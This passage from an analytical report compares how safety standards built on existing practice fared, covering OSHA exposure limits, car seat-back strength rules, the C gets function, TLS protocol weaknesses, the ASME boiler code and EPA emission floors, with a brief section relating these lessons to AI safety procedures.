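Robinson and colleagues thought OSHA was right to revise the table all at once but wrong to rely on ACGIH's list. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government institute responsible for giving OSHA scientific advice, had been publishing its own recommended limits since the 1970s. OSHA at first left NIOSH out of the project, then gave it six weeks to comment on the draft. NIOSH eventually submitted more than 4,000 pages. Its evidence suggested that OSHA's proposed limits were too weak for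 98 substances. NIOSH had recommended numerical limits for 50 of these, and OSHA's final limit was higher in every case. The median gap was a factor of 2.5, but the mean was a factor of 71 because a few gaps were very large, such as 1,000 for one form of chromium. OSHA also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommendations, because ACGIH had not evaluated them.

These figures cover only the substances on which the two agencies disagreed, so they exaggerate the gap across the whole table. NIOSH also testified that some of its own recommendations were out of date, though they were too weak rather than too strict. Still, OSHA had repeated its 1971 method of adopting limits that a private committee had already agreed on, so it inherited the committee's omissions along with its numbers.

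The new rule, which OSHA published in January 1989, was still a large improvement on the old table. It lowered 212 limits, set 164 for substances that had none, left 51 unchanged, and raised the limit for carbon dioxide.

Industry groups and trade unions both challenged the rule in court, and in July 1992 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck it down. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the court wanted detailed findings that each new limit would eliminate a significant risk and was feasible in every industry that used the chemical. OSHA had analysed risk and feasibility, but in less depth than it would have for a single substance. The requirement to show a significant risk dated only from a 1980 Supreme Court case about OSHA's earlier attempt to lower the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm.

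The court refused a rehearing, and the government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. On 23 March 1993 OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits and returned to the 1971 limits. In *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that formally removed the new limits, OSHA said that many of the limits it would now enforce were out of date and did not protect workers well enough.

A few parts of the 1989 rule survived. OSHA had settled a dispute over grain dust with a trade union federation and the grain industry, and the court let the grain dust limit stand. Twenty-five states and territories ran their own workplace safety programmes under their own laws, and some kept enforcing the 1989 limits or equivalent ones. Two factories with the same solvent in the air could therefore face different limits if they were in different states.

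Little had changed two decades later. OSHA reported in 2014 that, with few exceptions, it had not updated the limits since 1971. It had limits for about 470 substances, while the chemical industry's association estimated that about 8,300 were in significant commercial use. Unions and health experts wanted the table updated, and so did the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, which had written to the government in support of an update in 2011. The old limits are therefore unlikely to have lasted only because the companies that benefited from them defended them.

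### A car seat rule that every seat already passed

When a car is hit from behind, its seats push the occupants forwards. Their bodies press into the seat backs, which bend towards the rear. If a seat back bends too far, its occupant can slide up it and hit the back of the car or a child in the rear seat.

In November 1963 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a standards body for the car industry, published J879, a recommended practice for the strength of front seats. The federal seat rule of February 1967 mostly mirrored it. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024), a notice from the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that the federal rule required a seat back to withstand a turning force of 373 newton-metres around the hip of a seated person. On a typical seat, this is roughly the effect of pulling the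 top of the seat back towards the rear with a force equal to the weight of a 70-kilogram adult.

The figure in SAE's document was 480 newton-metres, but it was measured around a different point, where the seat frame joins its adjusters, so it can't be compared directly with the federal figure. The regulators never explained the change. SAE revised J879 in 1968 to match the federal figure. Neither seat-back strength requirement had changed by 2024.

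Derwyn Severy, who had tested seats at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in 1976 that seats from large and small cars, foreign and American, were about equally strong. All of them, even those from 30-year-old cars, were much stronger than the rule required. But Severy thought ordinary seats could cope only with light impacts, and in 1969 he had recommended a minimum of 11,300 newton-metres, about thirty times the federal figure.

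The rule therefore required less than carmakers were already doing. It could not have frozen their seats at 373 newton-metres, because the seats had been stronger than that for decades, and they kept getting stronger. Seats with a reclining mechanism on both sides, once rare and now common, averaged 1,970 newton-metres in the 1990s and 2,360 in the 2000s. Carmakers' practice changed even though the text of the standard did not, which is quite different from what happened with keyboards or railway gauges.

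A second rule also set a higher minimum than the seat rule did. From 1969, new cars had to have head restraints that could withstand a rearward push of 890 newtons, applied 65 millimetres below the top. The seat back has to hold the restraint up, so it has to resist that push as well. In 2004 NHTSA raised the required height of the restraint to 800 millimetres above the hip. The push then acts 0.735 metres above the hip, and the seat back must withstand

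890 × 0.735 = 654 newton-metres.

This is 1.75 times the figure in the seat rule, but NHTSA's tests had found that existing seats could withstand well over 654 newton-metres, so carmakers did not have to strengthen them.

### Fifty years of proposals

People have been asking NHTSA to raise the minimum, or replace it with a crash test, for most of the rule's life.

| Year | Proposal | What NHTSA did |
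|---|---|---|
| 1974 | NHTSA's own plan for a crash test, with a limit on how far a seat back may tilt | Dropped it in 1979 as a low priority |
| 1989 | The engineer Kenneth Saczalski asked for 6,330 newton-metres; Alan Cantor asked for a rule to stop people sliding up the seat | Agreed to consider both, did research for years, and closed the case in 2004 |
| 1998 | One petitioner asked for a crash test and another for the suspension of the rule | Agreed to consider both |
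| 2014–15 | Saczalski asked for 2,260 newton-metres and a crash test; Cantor asked for a crash test with a tilt limit of 15 degrees | Partly granted both in 2024 and asked for comments |

Hogan, who petitioned to suspend the rule, complained that carmakers were using compliance with it as a defence in court. If so, a requirement that every seat passed gave carmakers some legal protection without improving safety. This is one petitioner's allegation, though, and seats grew stronger, which suggests that the protection did not stop carmakers from improving them.

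NHTSA issued the 2024 notice because Congress had ordered it to. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 gave the government two years to begin updating the rule, and NHTSA was about eight months late. The notice only requested comments. It discussed merging the seat and head-restraint rules and testing whole seats with crash dummies at a low and a high speed, but it did not propose a new strength requirement. In June 2026, after a proposal that drew no comments, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 207; Seating Systems* (2026) amended the seat rule, but only to remove obsolete requirements.

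### Is a stronger seat a safer seat?

NHTSA hesitated mainly because engineers disagreed about whether stiffer seats would help. A seat that gives way absorbs some of the energy of the crash, as the front of a car does when it crumples. A rigid seat passes more of the force to the person in it and may then throw them forwards.

The balance matters because most crashes from behind are mild. Even when the car needs towing after a rear impact, only about 1 per cent of the people in it are seriously injured. Whiplash is far more common, with some estimates above 100,000 cases a year. NHTSA roughly calculates that more than three-quarters of these cases happen when the impact changes the car's speed by less than 20 kilometres per hour. A stronger seat might save a few lives in severe crashes but, if it were also stiffer, could cause thousands of neck injuries in mild ones.

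A 1997 study by Priya Prasad and colleagues supported this worry. They compared cars with pickup trucks, whose seats cannot tilt far because the cab wall is right behind them. People in the pickups were injured more often at every speed. But many of the pickups probably had no head restraints, which regulators did not require in trucks until the 1993 model year, so the stiff seats may not have caused the extra injuries. In laboratory tests, Prasad's team also measured higher loads on the neck and lower back in stiffer seats.

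On the other side, Saczalski recreated a crash that had killed a baby, with a large adult dummy in the front seat of a minivan and a dummy of a one-year-old behind it. The front seat gave way, the dummies' heads collided, and the child dummy's head injury score was 3,192, compared with a reference value of 390. With a much stronger seat from a convertible, the score was 36. NHTSA replied that he had tested only one model of car and two seats. It also had reservations about a 2008 study by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The study found that children behind a front seat that gave way had about twice the risk of injury, but it had not established that weak seats were the cause.

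The two aims may be more compatible than the old argument assumed. Strength is how much force a seat can take before it fails, and stiffness is how much it resists bending, so a seat can be strong and still bend gradually. In 2019, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published tests of 26 modern seats. All had the institute's top rating for protection in mild impacts, and all held an average-sized male dummy in place in a fairly severe one. But an average-sized dummy is a limited test. In one real crash of similar severity, a driver who weighed 141 kilograms came out of the seat and suffered critical injuries, while the 68-kilogram passenger had no recorded injury.

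General Motors argued that raising the 373 figure would not by itself produce a good seat, and developed a set of targets that also covered stiffness and twisting. Carmakers had an interest in avoiding new rules, and most opposed any change in 1989, though Mercedes-Benz supported a stricter rule. NHTSA's independent research was also inconclusive, so the uncertainty was real, even if it suited some of the companies.

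NHTSA also sees an advantage in the low minimum, since it leaves carmakers free to try new designs. That is true, but a low minimum doesn't protect someone who buys a car with the weakest seats on the market. Cantor tested newer cars and found seats between 2.5 and 10 times as strong as the rule required. A higher minimum would mostly affect seats near the bottom of that range.

### Was codification to blame?

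In both cases the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted a new figure. Congress let OSHA adopt about 400 limits without showing that any of them was right, but the appeals court then required the agency to make findings on risk and feasibility for every replacement. Regulators gave no reason for choosing 373 newton-metres in the seat rule, yet in 2024 NHTSA criticised Saczalski for not explaining why 2,260 was better than other possible figures.

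The old requirements may not have caused most of the delay. In 1989 OSHA also tried to regulate 164 chemicals for the first time, and these had no old limit to defend. If codification had been the main obstacle, their limits should have been easier to establish. But the court struck them down along with the rest, because OSHA needed the same kind of findings for a first limit as for a lower one. The chemicals with old limits were still better regulated after the ruling, since they went back to a weak limit while most of the others went back to having no federal limit.

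OSHA's ordinary rulemaking covered 26 substances in 19 years, a pace at which 400 would have taken nearly three centuries. Without the shortcut of 1971, most of these chemicals would probably have had no binding federal limit, and employers who took no precautions would have had no legal figure to meet. The old limits may still have slowed reform by making the problem look solved, but this history doesn't show whether they did.

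Courts and limited resources explain more of the delay over chemicals. The 1992 ruling removed 376 new or stricter limits that OSHA had already begun to enforce. Replacing them one by one would have required much more analysis, and OSHA complained in 2014 that the analyses kept getting more complex while its resources did not grow. Scientific doubt is a weaker excuse because, although individual chemicals were open to argument, ACGIH and NIOSH had both recommended limits below the 1971 figures for many of them.

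No court struck down a rule on seats, but resources played some part. NHTSA dropped its 1974 proposal to save its limited money for rules with larger benefits, and the agency has since become slower in general. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and that the agency had finished six by 2022, all late. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

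But unsettled science seems to have mattered most, because NHTSA revised other old rules about the same kind of crash. In 2003 it adopted a harsher rear-impact test for fuel systems. In 2004 it tightened the head-restraint rule, which was almost as old as the seat rule and subject to the same law. It estimated that better head restraints would prevent about 17,000 whiplash injuries a year. It could not show that a higher minimum for seat strength would prevent more injuries than it caused, and it gave up on that change in 2004 too.

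## What happened when software standards recorded insecure existing practice?

Engineers could not agree on whether a stricter car seat rule would make people safer. The evidence is clearer in software security, because a researcher can often prove that a method is unsafe by breaking it. The first official standard for the C programming language and the first IETF standard for protecting web traffic both included methods that experts already knew were weak.

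### The gets function and the 1988 worm

A program that reads text needs somewhere to put it, so the programmer sets aside a piece of memory, known as a buffer. In C, the program can then use a ready-made function named gets to copy a line of text into the buffer:

```c
char line[512];   /* set aside 512 bytes */
gets(line);       /* copy in a line of any length */
```

The gets function receives the buffer's location but not its size, so if the line is too long, it keeps copying and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. That can include the return address, which is where the computer continues when the current routine ends. Someone who controls the input can replace this address and make the computer run instructions contained in the input.

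On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program*, it spread to thousands of machines and disrupted internet connections for many days. One of its targets was fingerd, a program that gave people on other computers information about a machine's users. In *Insecure hardware*, a post in an online discussion of C, a programmer explained that the worm sent fingerd a 536-byte line, but fingerd's buffer held only 512. The line contained machine instructions, and the part that overflowed replaced the return address with one inside the buffer.

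UC Davis' *Vulnerability Description* recommends a one-line repair, replacing `gets(line)` with `fgets(line, sizeof(line), stdin)`. Like `gets`, `fgets` reads a line, but the programmer has to give it the buffer's size, and it stops reading when the buffer is full.

### Why the C committee kept gets

When the worm struck, a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had almost finished the C standard. Its instructions were to write an after-the-fact standard. In the *Rationale for American National Standard for Information Systems*, which accompanied the draft, the committee wrote that its charter "clearly mandates the Committee to codify common existing practice". For the library of ready-made functions, it started from a 1984 standard from a group of Unix users, and that standard included gets.

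The committee noted in the Rationale that gets has no limit to stop it from overwriting memory and that fgets can do the same job. It gave no specific reason for keeping gets, but its general principles suggest one. The first principle was "Existing code is important, existing implementations are not", meaning that compilers might have to change but most programs should keep working. Another was "Trust the programmer".

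Committee member Doug Gwyn was more explicit. Twelve days after the worm, in *retiring gets(3)*, Gwyn (1988) told other programmers that the committee had debated removing gets more than once and had refused because a lot of existing code relied on it. Geoff Collyer countered that people should fix that code, since an attacker could always defeat a program that used gets. Gwyn replied that he used gets safely and that Collyer wanted to protect "the programmer who is too stupid to protect himself". Two weeks later, Gwyn called the matter closed.

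Gwyn's argument was reasonable for programs that read only text their own author had prepared. But fingerd read whatever strangers sent it, and experts had already warned about such uses. Another post in the *retiring gets(3)* discussion quotes two C textbooks, one of which said that gets "can seldom be used in reliable programs".

The committee was willing to depart from existing practice to make C work on more machines, but it did not do the same to make gets safe. It replaced the Unix function for deleting files because the function's definition was too specific to Unix, and it left out a popular memory function that some machines could not run efficiently. It also changed a detail of how programs print numbers, and accepted that some existing code would need rewriting.

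### How gets left the standard

ANSI's 1989 C standard included gets. The international committee that later took over the language kept the function in the 1999 edition and this time gave a reason, which Benson-Manica's forum thread *gets() rationale* reproduces. The committee thought gets was convenient when the programmer had adequate control over the input, and that it needed a specification because it was "longstanding existing practice."

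Gwyn (2006), in *gets is generally unsafe*, acknowledged that many people took the presence of gets in the standard as evidence that the committee was inept or did not care about reliability. He still opposed removing it. As a compromise, he proposed that gets copy no more than a fixed number of characters. Many programmers already used that number as their buffer size, so the limit would have protected many old programs without any change to their code, though not those with smaller buffers.

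The committee instead marked gets as obsolete in a correction to the 1999 standard. *On The Removal of gets()* (Stoughton, 2009) then proposed deleting it. Stoughton wrote that programmers had already almost completely stopped using gets in production code, and that it survived mainly in test suites. The committee deleted it in the 2011 edition. *Remove gets from &lt;cstdio&gt;* (Wakely, 2013) found that the standard for C++, a related language, still listed gets, even though the C standard it relied on no longer defined the function.

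The 1989 standard also contained fgets, so it did not force anyone to use gets. As with car seats, practice improved while the standard's text stayed the same. But the standard made it harder for a compiler company to protect its customers by dropping gets. Gwyn had warned in 1988 that a company that dropped it would not conform to the standard and would lose the many buyers expected to require conformance.

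The committee could have left gets out of the standard in 1989 and avoided this without breaking old programs. As Stoughton pointed out, companies are free to supply functions that are not in the standard, so they could have kept gets for customers who needed it. However, programmers could no longer have counted on every compiler to supply it.

### A known weakness in TLS 1.0

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the main protocol for protecting web traffic. A browser and a website use it to agree on secret keys, encrypt what they send each other and detect tampering. A chapter of van der Merwe's *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018) covers its history, updating a 2016 paper she wrote with Kenneth Paterson. The browser company Netscape released the protocol in 1995 as Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). As online shopping grew, the IETF decided in 1996 to standardise a version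 of the protocol, which it published with few changes as TLS 1.0 in 1999.

One weakness that TLS 1.0 inherited was in how it encrypted data in blocks. Encrypting each block separately would always turn the same text into the same result, so an eavesdropper could spot repetitions. To prevent this, TLS combined each block with the encrypted version of the previous block before encrypting it. The first block of a message had no block before it, so it needed a starting value, called an initialisation vector, which an attacker should not be able to predict. TLS 1.0 used the last encrypted block of the previous message, which anyone watching the connection had already seen.

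For example, suppose each block is a single digit, and combining two digits means adding them and keeping the last digit of the sum. The secret digit is 7 and the value before it is 5. The browser adds them to get 12, keeps the 2 and encrypts it as, say, K. An eavesdropper sees the 5 and the K but not the 7, and she knows the next starting value will be 9.

To test whether the secret is 7, she tricks the browser into sending a 3. The browser adds 9 to get 12, keeps the 2 and encrypts it, which produces K again and confirms her guess. To test 6, she would make it send a 2, and the browser would encrypt a 1, which would not produce K. If she could not predict the 9, she would not know which digit to make the browser send.

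A real block of 16 bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But if the attacker can arrange the text so that only one byte in the block is unknown, she needs at most 256 guesses. She can then do the same for the next byte, so a 16-byte secret takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo showed that this could work in practice. Their attack, BEAST, used malicious code in the victim's browser to recover the cookie that keeps someone logged in to a website. It also needed a separate, unpatched flaw in the browser.

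| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Phillip Rogaway points out the underlying weakness |
| 1999 | The IETF publishes TLS 1.0, which contains it |
| 2006 | The IETF removes it in TLS 1.1 |
| 2011 | Duong and Rizzo exploit it |
| 2018 | About 90 per cent of surveyed websites still support TLS 1.0 |
| 2021 | The IETF prohibits both TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 |

The IETF had therefore corrected the standard five years before BEAST, but much of the web was still using the old version.

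### Release, break, patch

Van der Merwe and Paterson describe the standardisation of early TLS versions as reactive. The IETF's working group designed and released a version, researchers broke it, and the group issued a patch or corrected the next version. The group often blocked only the specific attack and left the underlying design unchanged.

For example, TLS added its tamper check to a message before encrypting it, so the receiver had to decrypt a message before checking whether someone had altered it. After the release of TLS 1.0, Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker could send altered messages and learn about the hidden text from the receiver's reactions. In TLS 1.1 the working group tried to make the receiver take the same time whatever was wrong with a message. The group knew a small difference remained but thought nobody could exploit it. Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited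 it in 2013. The full repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, and van der Merwe thinks replacing the design earlier would have been less work.

In another case, Daniel Bleichenbacher found an attack in 1998 on the format SSL used to encrypt the secret that a browser sends to a website. A more secure format was available by the time of TLS 1.1, but the working group kept the old one in both TLS 1.1 and 1.2, with a workaround, for compatibility with earlier versions. Researchers later found ways to revive the attack. This is better evidence of lock-in than the chemical limits or the car seats, because the group had a better method and gave compatibility as its reason for not using it.

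Van der Merwe found that people who worked with TLS tended to want a working attack before replacing a weak method. Many websites responded to the BEAST attack by switching to RC4, an older cipher that researchers had criticised for more than a decade. In February 2015, about 75 per cent of roughly 150,000 surveyed websites still accepted RC4, partly because the known attacks on it were impractical. One earlier attack needed about 17 billion encrypted copies of a secret.

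Garman, Paterson and Van der Merwe set out to make using the RC4 cipher indefensible. With about 67 million encrypted copies of a six-character password, they could recover it within five tries 44.5 per cent of the time. The IETF prohibited RC4 in 2015, the major browser makers disabled it, and its use fell rapidly.

The working group had some excuses for reacting late. Few academic researchers took part in its work, and their tools for analysing whole protocols were immature. Researchers also gained the most recognition for breaking a published standard, so they had little reason to help improve a draft.

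### Analysing TLS 1.3 before its release

The working group began drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014 and invited researchers to attack the drafts. Van der Merwe and Paterson call this proactive standardisation, because researchers find flaws and the group fixes them before the release. The process relied heavily on formal analysis, in which researchers describe a protocol and its goals mathematically and try to prove that no attacker of a given kind can defeat those goals. By draft 21 the group had listed eight goals for the opening exchange between browser and website. One was that only the browser and the website should know the resulting keys. Another was that someone who later stole the website's long-term key should not be able to read past connections.

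The analysis found several problems in time:

- Van der Merwe and three colleagues used a program called Tamarin to analyse draft 10, and found that it met its main goals. They also modelled a feature planned for draft 11, which let a website ask for a user's identity after the connection had started. They discovered that an attacker could use it to impersonate the user, and the working group fixed the feature before adding it.
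- Under one proposed design, an attacker who gained access to a website's signing key just once could have gone on impersonating the site for a long time. The group changed what the website had to sign, at some cost in speed.
- Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues analysed draft 18 and described how an attacker could resend a logged-in user's data when the browser used a new fast-start option. The group had never claimed to prevent such repeats, but it added warnings.
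- In draft 21, van der Merwe and her colleagues found that a website could silently reject a user's proof of identity, so the user's software could not be sure whether the website had accepted it.

The group also removed many older methods that attacks had exploited, including RC4 and the block encryption that BEAST targeted. It published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, more than four years after the first draft. The drafts changed so much that an analysis could be out of date within months.

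Formal analysis can only rule out attacks on the parts of a protocol that researchers include in their description. Several papers had proved parts of TLS 1.2 secure, but in 2014 researchers broke its user authentication by combining different ways of starting a connection, which nobody had analysed together. Another team analysed draft 10 of TLS 1.3 and missed the impersonation problem, probably because the feature that caused it was not yet officially part of the protocol.

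### The 2026 dispute over formal analysis

The working group has since set up a process, known as FATT, for deciding which proposed changes need formal analysis. In 2026 the group's members argued over how to apply the process to ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. One proposal would let browsers and websites use ML-KEM alone, and another was for a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method.

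Nadim Kobeissi formally analyzed both designs. In a June 2026 message to the group's mailing list, Sardar (2026) endorsed a summary of the results. Both designs were secure within Kobeissi's model, and the hybrid stayed secure unless an attacker broke both parts. Reusing certain key material could expose past connections.

The results did not settle which design was better. One participant argued that a quantum computer would break the older method anyway, so the hybrid would then be no safer than ML-KEM alone. Sardar replied that people disputed how many of the older keys a quantum computer could break. Kobeissi's type of analysis can't resolve this, because it only works out what follows from assumptions about which components an attacker can break. The draft on using ML-KEM alone marked that option as not recommended, while a separate draft recommended the hybrid.

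Sardar also complained that after he had written a whole document explaining why the ML-KEM proposal needed a review, others asked him to justify the request further. He thought the FATT process should have answered those questions. He described months of dispute and several appeals, and hoped that Kobeissi's analysis would end them. This is only his side of the argument, but it shows that a working group can agree in principle on analysis before release and still disagree about who has to show that a particular change needs it.

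### Writing, deploying and withdrawing

A better standard does not protect anyone until people use it, and it may not protect them fully until they stop accepting the old one. The delays at each stage differed greatly between `gets` and the starting values in TLS.

| Stage | gets | Starting values in TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a better standard | No delay, because the 1989 standard already included fgets | 7 years, from TLS 1.0 in 1999 to TLS 1.1 in 2006 |
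| Deploying it | Almost complete in production code by 2009 | About 85 per cent of surveyed websites supported TLS 1.1 in 2018, and about 90 per cent supported TLS 1.2 |
| Withdrawing the old method | 22 years, from 1989 to 2011 | 15 years, from 2006 to 2021 |

New versions of TLS spread slowly, partly because the browser and the website both have to support a version to use it. The developers in the example of choosing a test face the same coordination problem. A programmer, by contrast, could replace gets with fgets without anyone else's agreement. Companies were also slow to add new TLS versions to their software, and website operators were slow to install them.

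TLS reduces the coordination problem by letting the client and server negotiate which version to use, so a website can add a new version while keeping the old one for visitors who need it. But this also makes the old version easier to keep. Operators see no immediate harm from leaving it on, and removing it may turn away visitors with old software.

Support for an old, insecure protocol can harm even people who have upgraded. A 2016 attack called DROWN let attackers use a website's support for SSL version 2, from the 1990s, to break connections that used newer versions of TLS. The IETF had prohibited SSL version 2 in 2011, but about 3.5 per cent of surveyed websites still supported it in February 2018. RC4 disappeared faster, partly because a few browser makers could disable it for most of the web.

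### Do AI safety procedures have an installed base?

Most AI safety procedures have little installed base, meaning equipment or software that people already use and would have to replace or update. A frontier developer runs its tests internally and can change them without making its models incompatible with anyone else's products. Few companies are involved, whereas TLS depends on a vast number of browsers and servers. Developers could probably adopt a better test for dangerous capabilities within months, unless a law or contract required the old one. Running both tests would not weaken the new one, whereas continuing to support SSL version 2 could weaken newer versions of TLS.

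Some safeguards do have an installed base. When a company publishes a model's weights, other people make copies that the company can't update or recall. If the model's safeguards are weak, they stay weak in every copy that nobody replaces. A shared way for AI agents to prove their identity to websites would need software on both the agents and the websites, so it could become as hard to withdraw as an old version of TLS.

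For most AI safety procedures, though, writing the better standard will probably take longer than deploying it. The TLS researchers could check each draft against precise goals, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a safe AI model. Standards writers may therefore be tempted to wait until a failure reveals what to fix, as the TLS working group often did, even though the first failure could be catastrophic.

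## When has standardising existing practice raised safety?

American engineers also standardised steam boilers only after disasters. They openly based their code on what the industry already did, and it is one of the best-known successes among safety standards.

One reason to base a standard on good companies' practices is that their methods are tried and feasible. Another is that it makes careless companies catch up while requiring little change from careful ones. If the careless companies cause most of the accidents, the standard can save lives even if it introduces no new methods.

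### The Brockton explosion

Steam pushes outwards on a boiler's closed metal shell. When a shell gave way, the boiler could travel half a mile or more, according to Fitch in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. In 1880, 170 American boilers exploded and killed 259 people, according to an insurer's records quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. By the early 1900s, Cook writes in *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, there were 300 to 400 violent explosions a year, and boiler accidents killed 400 to 500 people.

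On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot through three floors and the roof. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, the factory was using an old boiler while the newer one was under maintenance. The building collapsed, burning coals set fire to the wreckage, and 58 people died.

The New England Historical Society blames the boiler's lap joints, where rivets held together the overlapping edges of two steel plates. These joints tended to develop cracks that inspectors could not see. A better method already existed, the butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge and rivets fasten strips of steel over the join.

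Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Ohio followed with its own law in 1911, and other states wrote their own codes, so makers had to satisfy each state separately. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 different stamps.

### What the boiler code copied

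The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on a single code in 1911. Its president, Edward Meier, proposed the idea, and ASME notes that he also ran a boiler company. The committee's chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. Other members included two professors, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two boiler manufacturers.

Much of the practice they recorded probably came from an insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Hartford had inspected boilers since 1866, and in 1888 it developed specifications for them, which the boiler makers' association adopted a year later. Hartford had to pay when a boiler it had approved exploded, so its interests differed from those of the industry scientists who advised on workplace chemicals. It also saw boilers from many makers, in use and after years of wear.

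The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprints the committee's covering letter and most of the code. The committee's main aim was safe boilers, but it also tried to avoid hardship from "departing too widely from present practice". It copied some of its specifications for metal word for word from another standards body.

The code still demanded a definite level of safety. A new boiler could run at no more than a fifth of the pressure that would burst it:

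maximum pressure = (S × t × E) ÷ (R × 5)

S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate and R is the radius of the shell. E is the strength of the weakest seam as a fraction of the solid plate's. For example, a shell might have a radius of 30 inches, half-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, and a seam 80 per cent as strong as the plate. It would burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the code allowed 147.

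The code also required butt joints along the length of any new shell more than 36 inches across. Smaller shells could have lap joints, but only at pressures up to 100 pounds per square inch. Both joints were existing practice, and the committee required the safer one for the boilers that could do the most damage.

ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some boiler makers opposed limits on pressure, and that one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. In California, local makers feared that eastern companies would take over the market. But Cook found that the state's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after California adopted the code than in the previous ten, and sold them for 30 per cent less. Demand could have grown for other reasons, though a single design for every state would plausibly have cut costs.

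The rules were easier on old boilers than on new ones. From 1917 California let a lap-jointed boiler less than ten years old run at up to 1/4.5 of its bursting pressure, but limited a new boiler to 1/5. The limit became stricter as the lap-jointed boiler aged, reaching 1/5.5 after twenty years. The Brockton boiler was old, so a code that was strictest about new boilers could prevent such accidents only gradually.

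### Did the code prevent explosions?

Deaths from boiler accidents had fallen by the late 1990s. ACHR News' *Report Cites Causes of Boiler Accidents* gives nine deaths in 1998 and 21 in 1999, including those from other pressure vessels. ASME, which has an interest in defending its code, calls the safety record of equipment built to it outstanding.

Two counts almost a century apart can't show how much of the fall was due to the code, because much else changed. In about 1916, Fitch expected accidents of all kinds to decline as states made employers compensate injured workers. Factories were replacing two or three small boilers with one large one, and some were turning to electricity. Engineers later developed reliable flame controls and began to X-ray welded drums.

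Federal regulators took control of the design and inspection of locomotive boilers a few years before Fitch wrote. Fitch noticed fewer locomotive explosions in the latest year or two of statistics. ASME's code for stationary boilers did not apply to locomotives, so this decline is evidence for regulating boilers but not for that code.

Inspection may have mattered as much as the written rules. Hartford's inspectors found 23,063 dangerous defects in 1920 alone, according to Cook. They looked for defects such as corrosion and faulty gauges, which often develop after a boiler leaves the factory. Inspection did not always prevent explosions. In December 1910, a second-hand boiler exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, and killed 17 people. A state inspector had approved it that year, but a faulty gauge let the pressure rise too high.

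The best evidence that the code raised safety is that it restricted a known cause of explosions, the type of joint that had failed at Brockton. Stamps and inspections gave makers a strong reason to comply. The code very probably saved lives, though nobody can tell how many from the overall death toll.

The code also did not stop boiler makers from adopting better methods. In 1914 its allowance for welded seams covered only forge welding, in which workers heat two pieces of metal and hammer or press them together. By the 1930s makers could get drums approved under the code if they were made by fusion welding, which melts the metal. The original committee had asked ASME to appoint a permanent successor that would meet at least once every two years.

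State law moved more slowly than the committee. California printed the whole 1914 edition in its safety orders and did not revise them until 1925. Still, eight years was a short delay compared with the decades that federal law kept the 1968 exposure limits.

### The average of the best 12 per cent

The boiler committee had to judge whose practice was good, but for hazardous air pollutants Congress settled that question in the Clean Air Act. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, explained that Congress wanted plants to pollute no more than "their best performing peers".

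The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides plants into categories. For existing plants in a category, the limit must be at least as strict as the average performance of the best 12 per cent. The agency collects emissions data through questionnaires and other sources, ranks the plants and averages the top group (EPA 2015). If a category has fewer than 30 plants, it uses the best five. *The DC Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor* (Friedland 2002) explains that a new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant.

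Suppose a category has 50 plants, so the best 12 per cent are six plants. These six emit 10, 12, 12, 14, 15 and 15 units of a pollutant, an average of 13. Of the other 44 plants, 22 emit 30 units each and 22 emit 46 each. All 50 together emit 1,750 units. The table shows what would happen under different reference practices if every plant above the limit cut its emissions exactly to the limit.

| Reference practice | Limit | Plants that must improve | Total emissions |
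|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plant | 46 | 0 | 1,750 |
| Average plant | 35 | 22 | 1,508 |
| Median plant | 30 | 22 | 1,398 |
| Average of the best six | 13 | 47 | 645 |
| Best plant | 10 | 49 | 500 |

All of these limits are based on existing practice, but they would have very different effects. A limit based on the average plant would cut emissions by 14 per cent, while one based on the best six plants would cut them by 63 per cent. Even three of those six would have to improve to meet it.

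After setting the minimum, the EPA decides whether a stricter limit is achievable (D.C. Circuit, 2013). It must also review its standards at least every eight years and revise them as necessary.

This method spares the EPA much of OSHA's burden of proving risk and feasibility for each workplace chemical. The EPA bases its minimum standard on what the best plants emit, so it doesn't first have to work out how many people a particular concentration would harm. Those plants' performance is also evidence that the limit is achievable.

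### Disputes about who is best

The formula is still open to argument, and companies and environmental groups have taken the EPA to court over it. A court opinion on Justia describes a dispute about plants that burn hazardous waste. The EPA had taken the best 12 per cent of the plants for which it had data and treated the control technology of the median plant in that group as the "average". The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged this approach.

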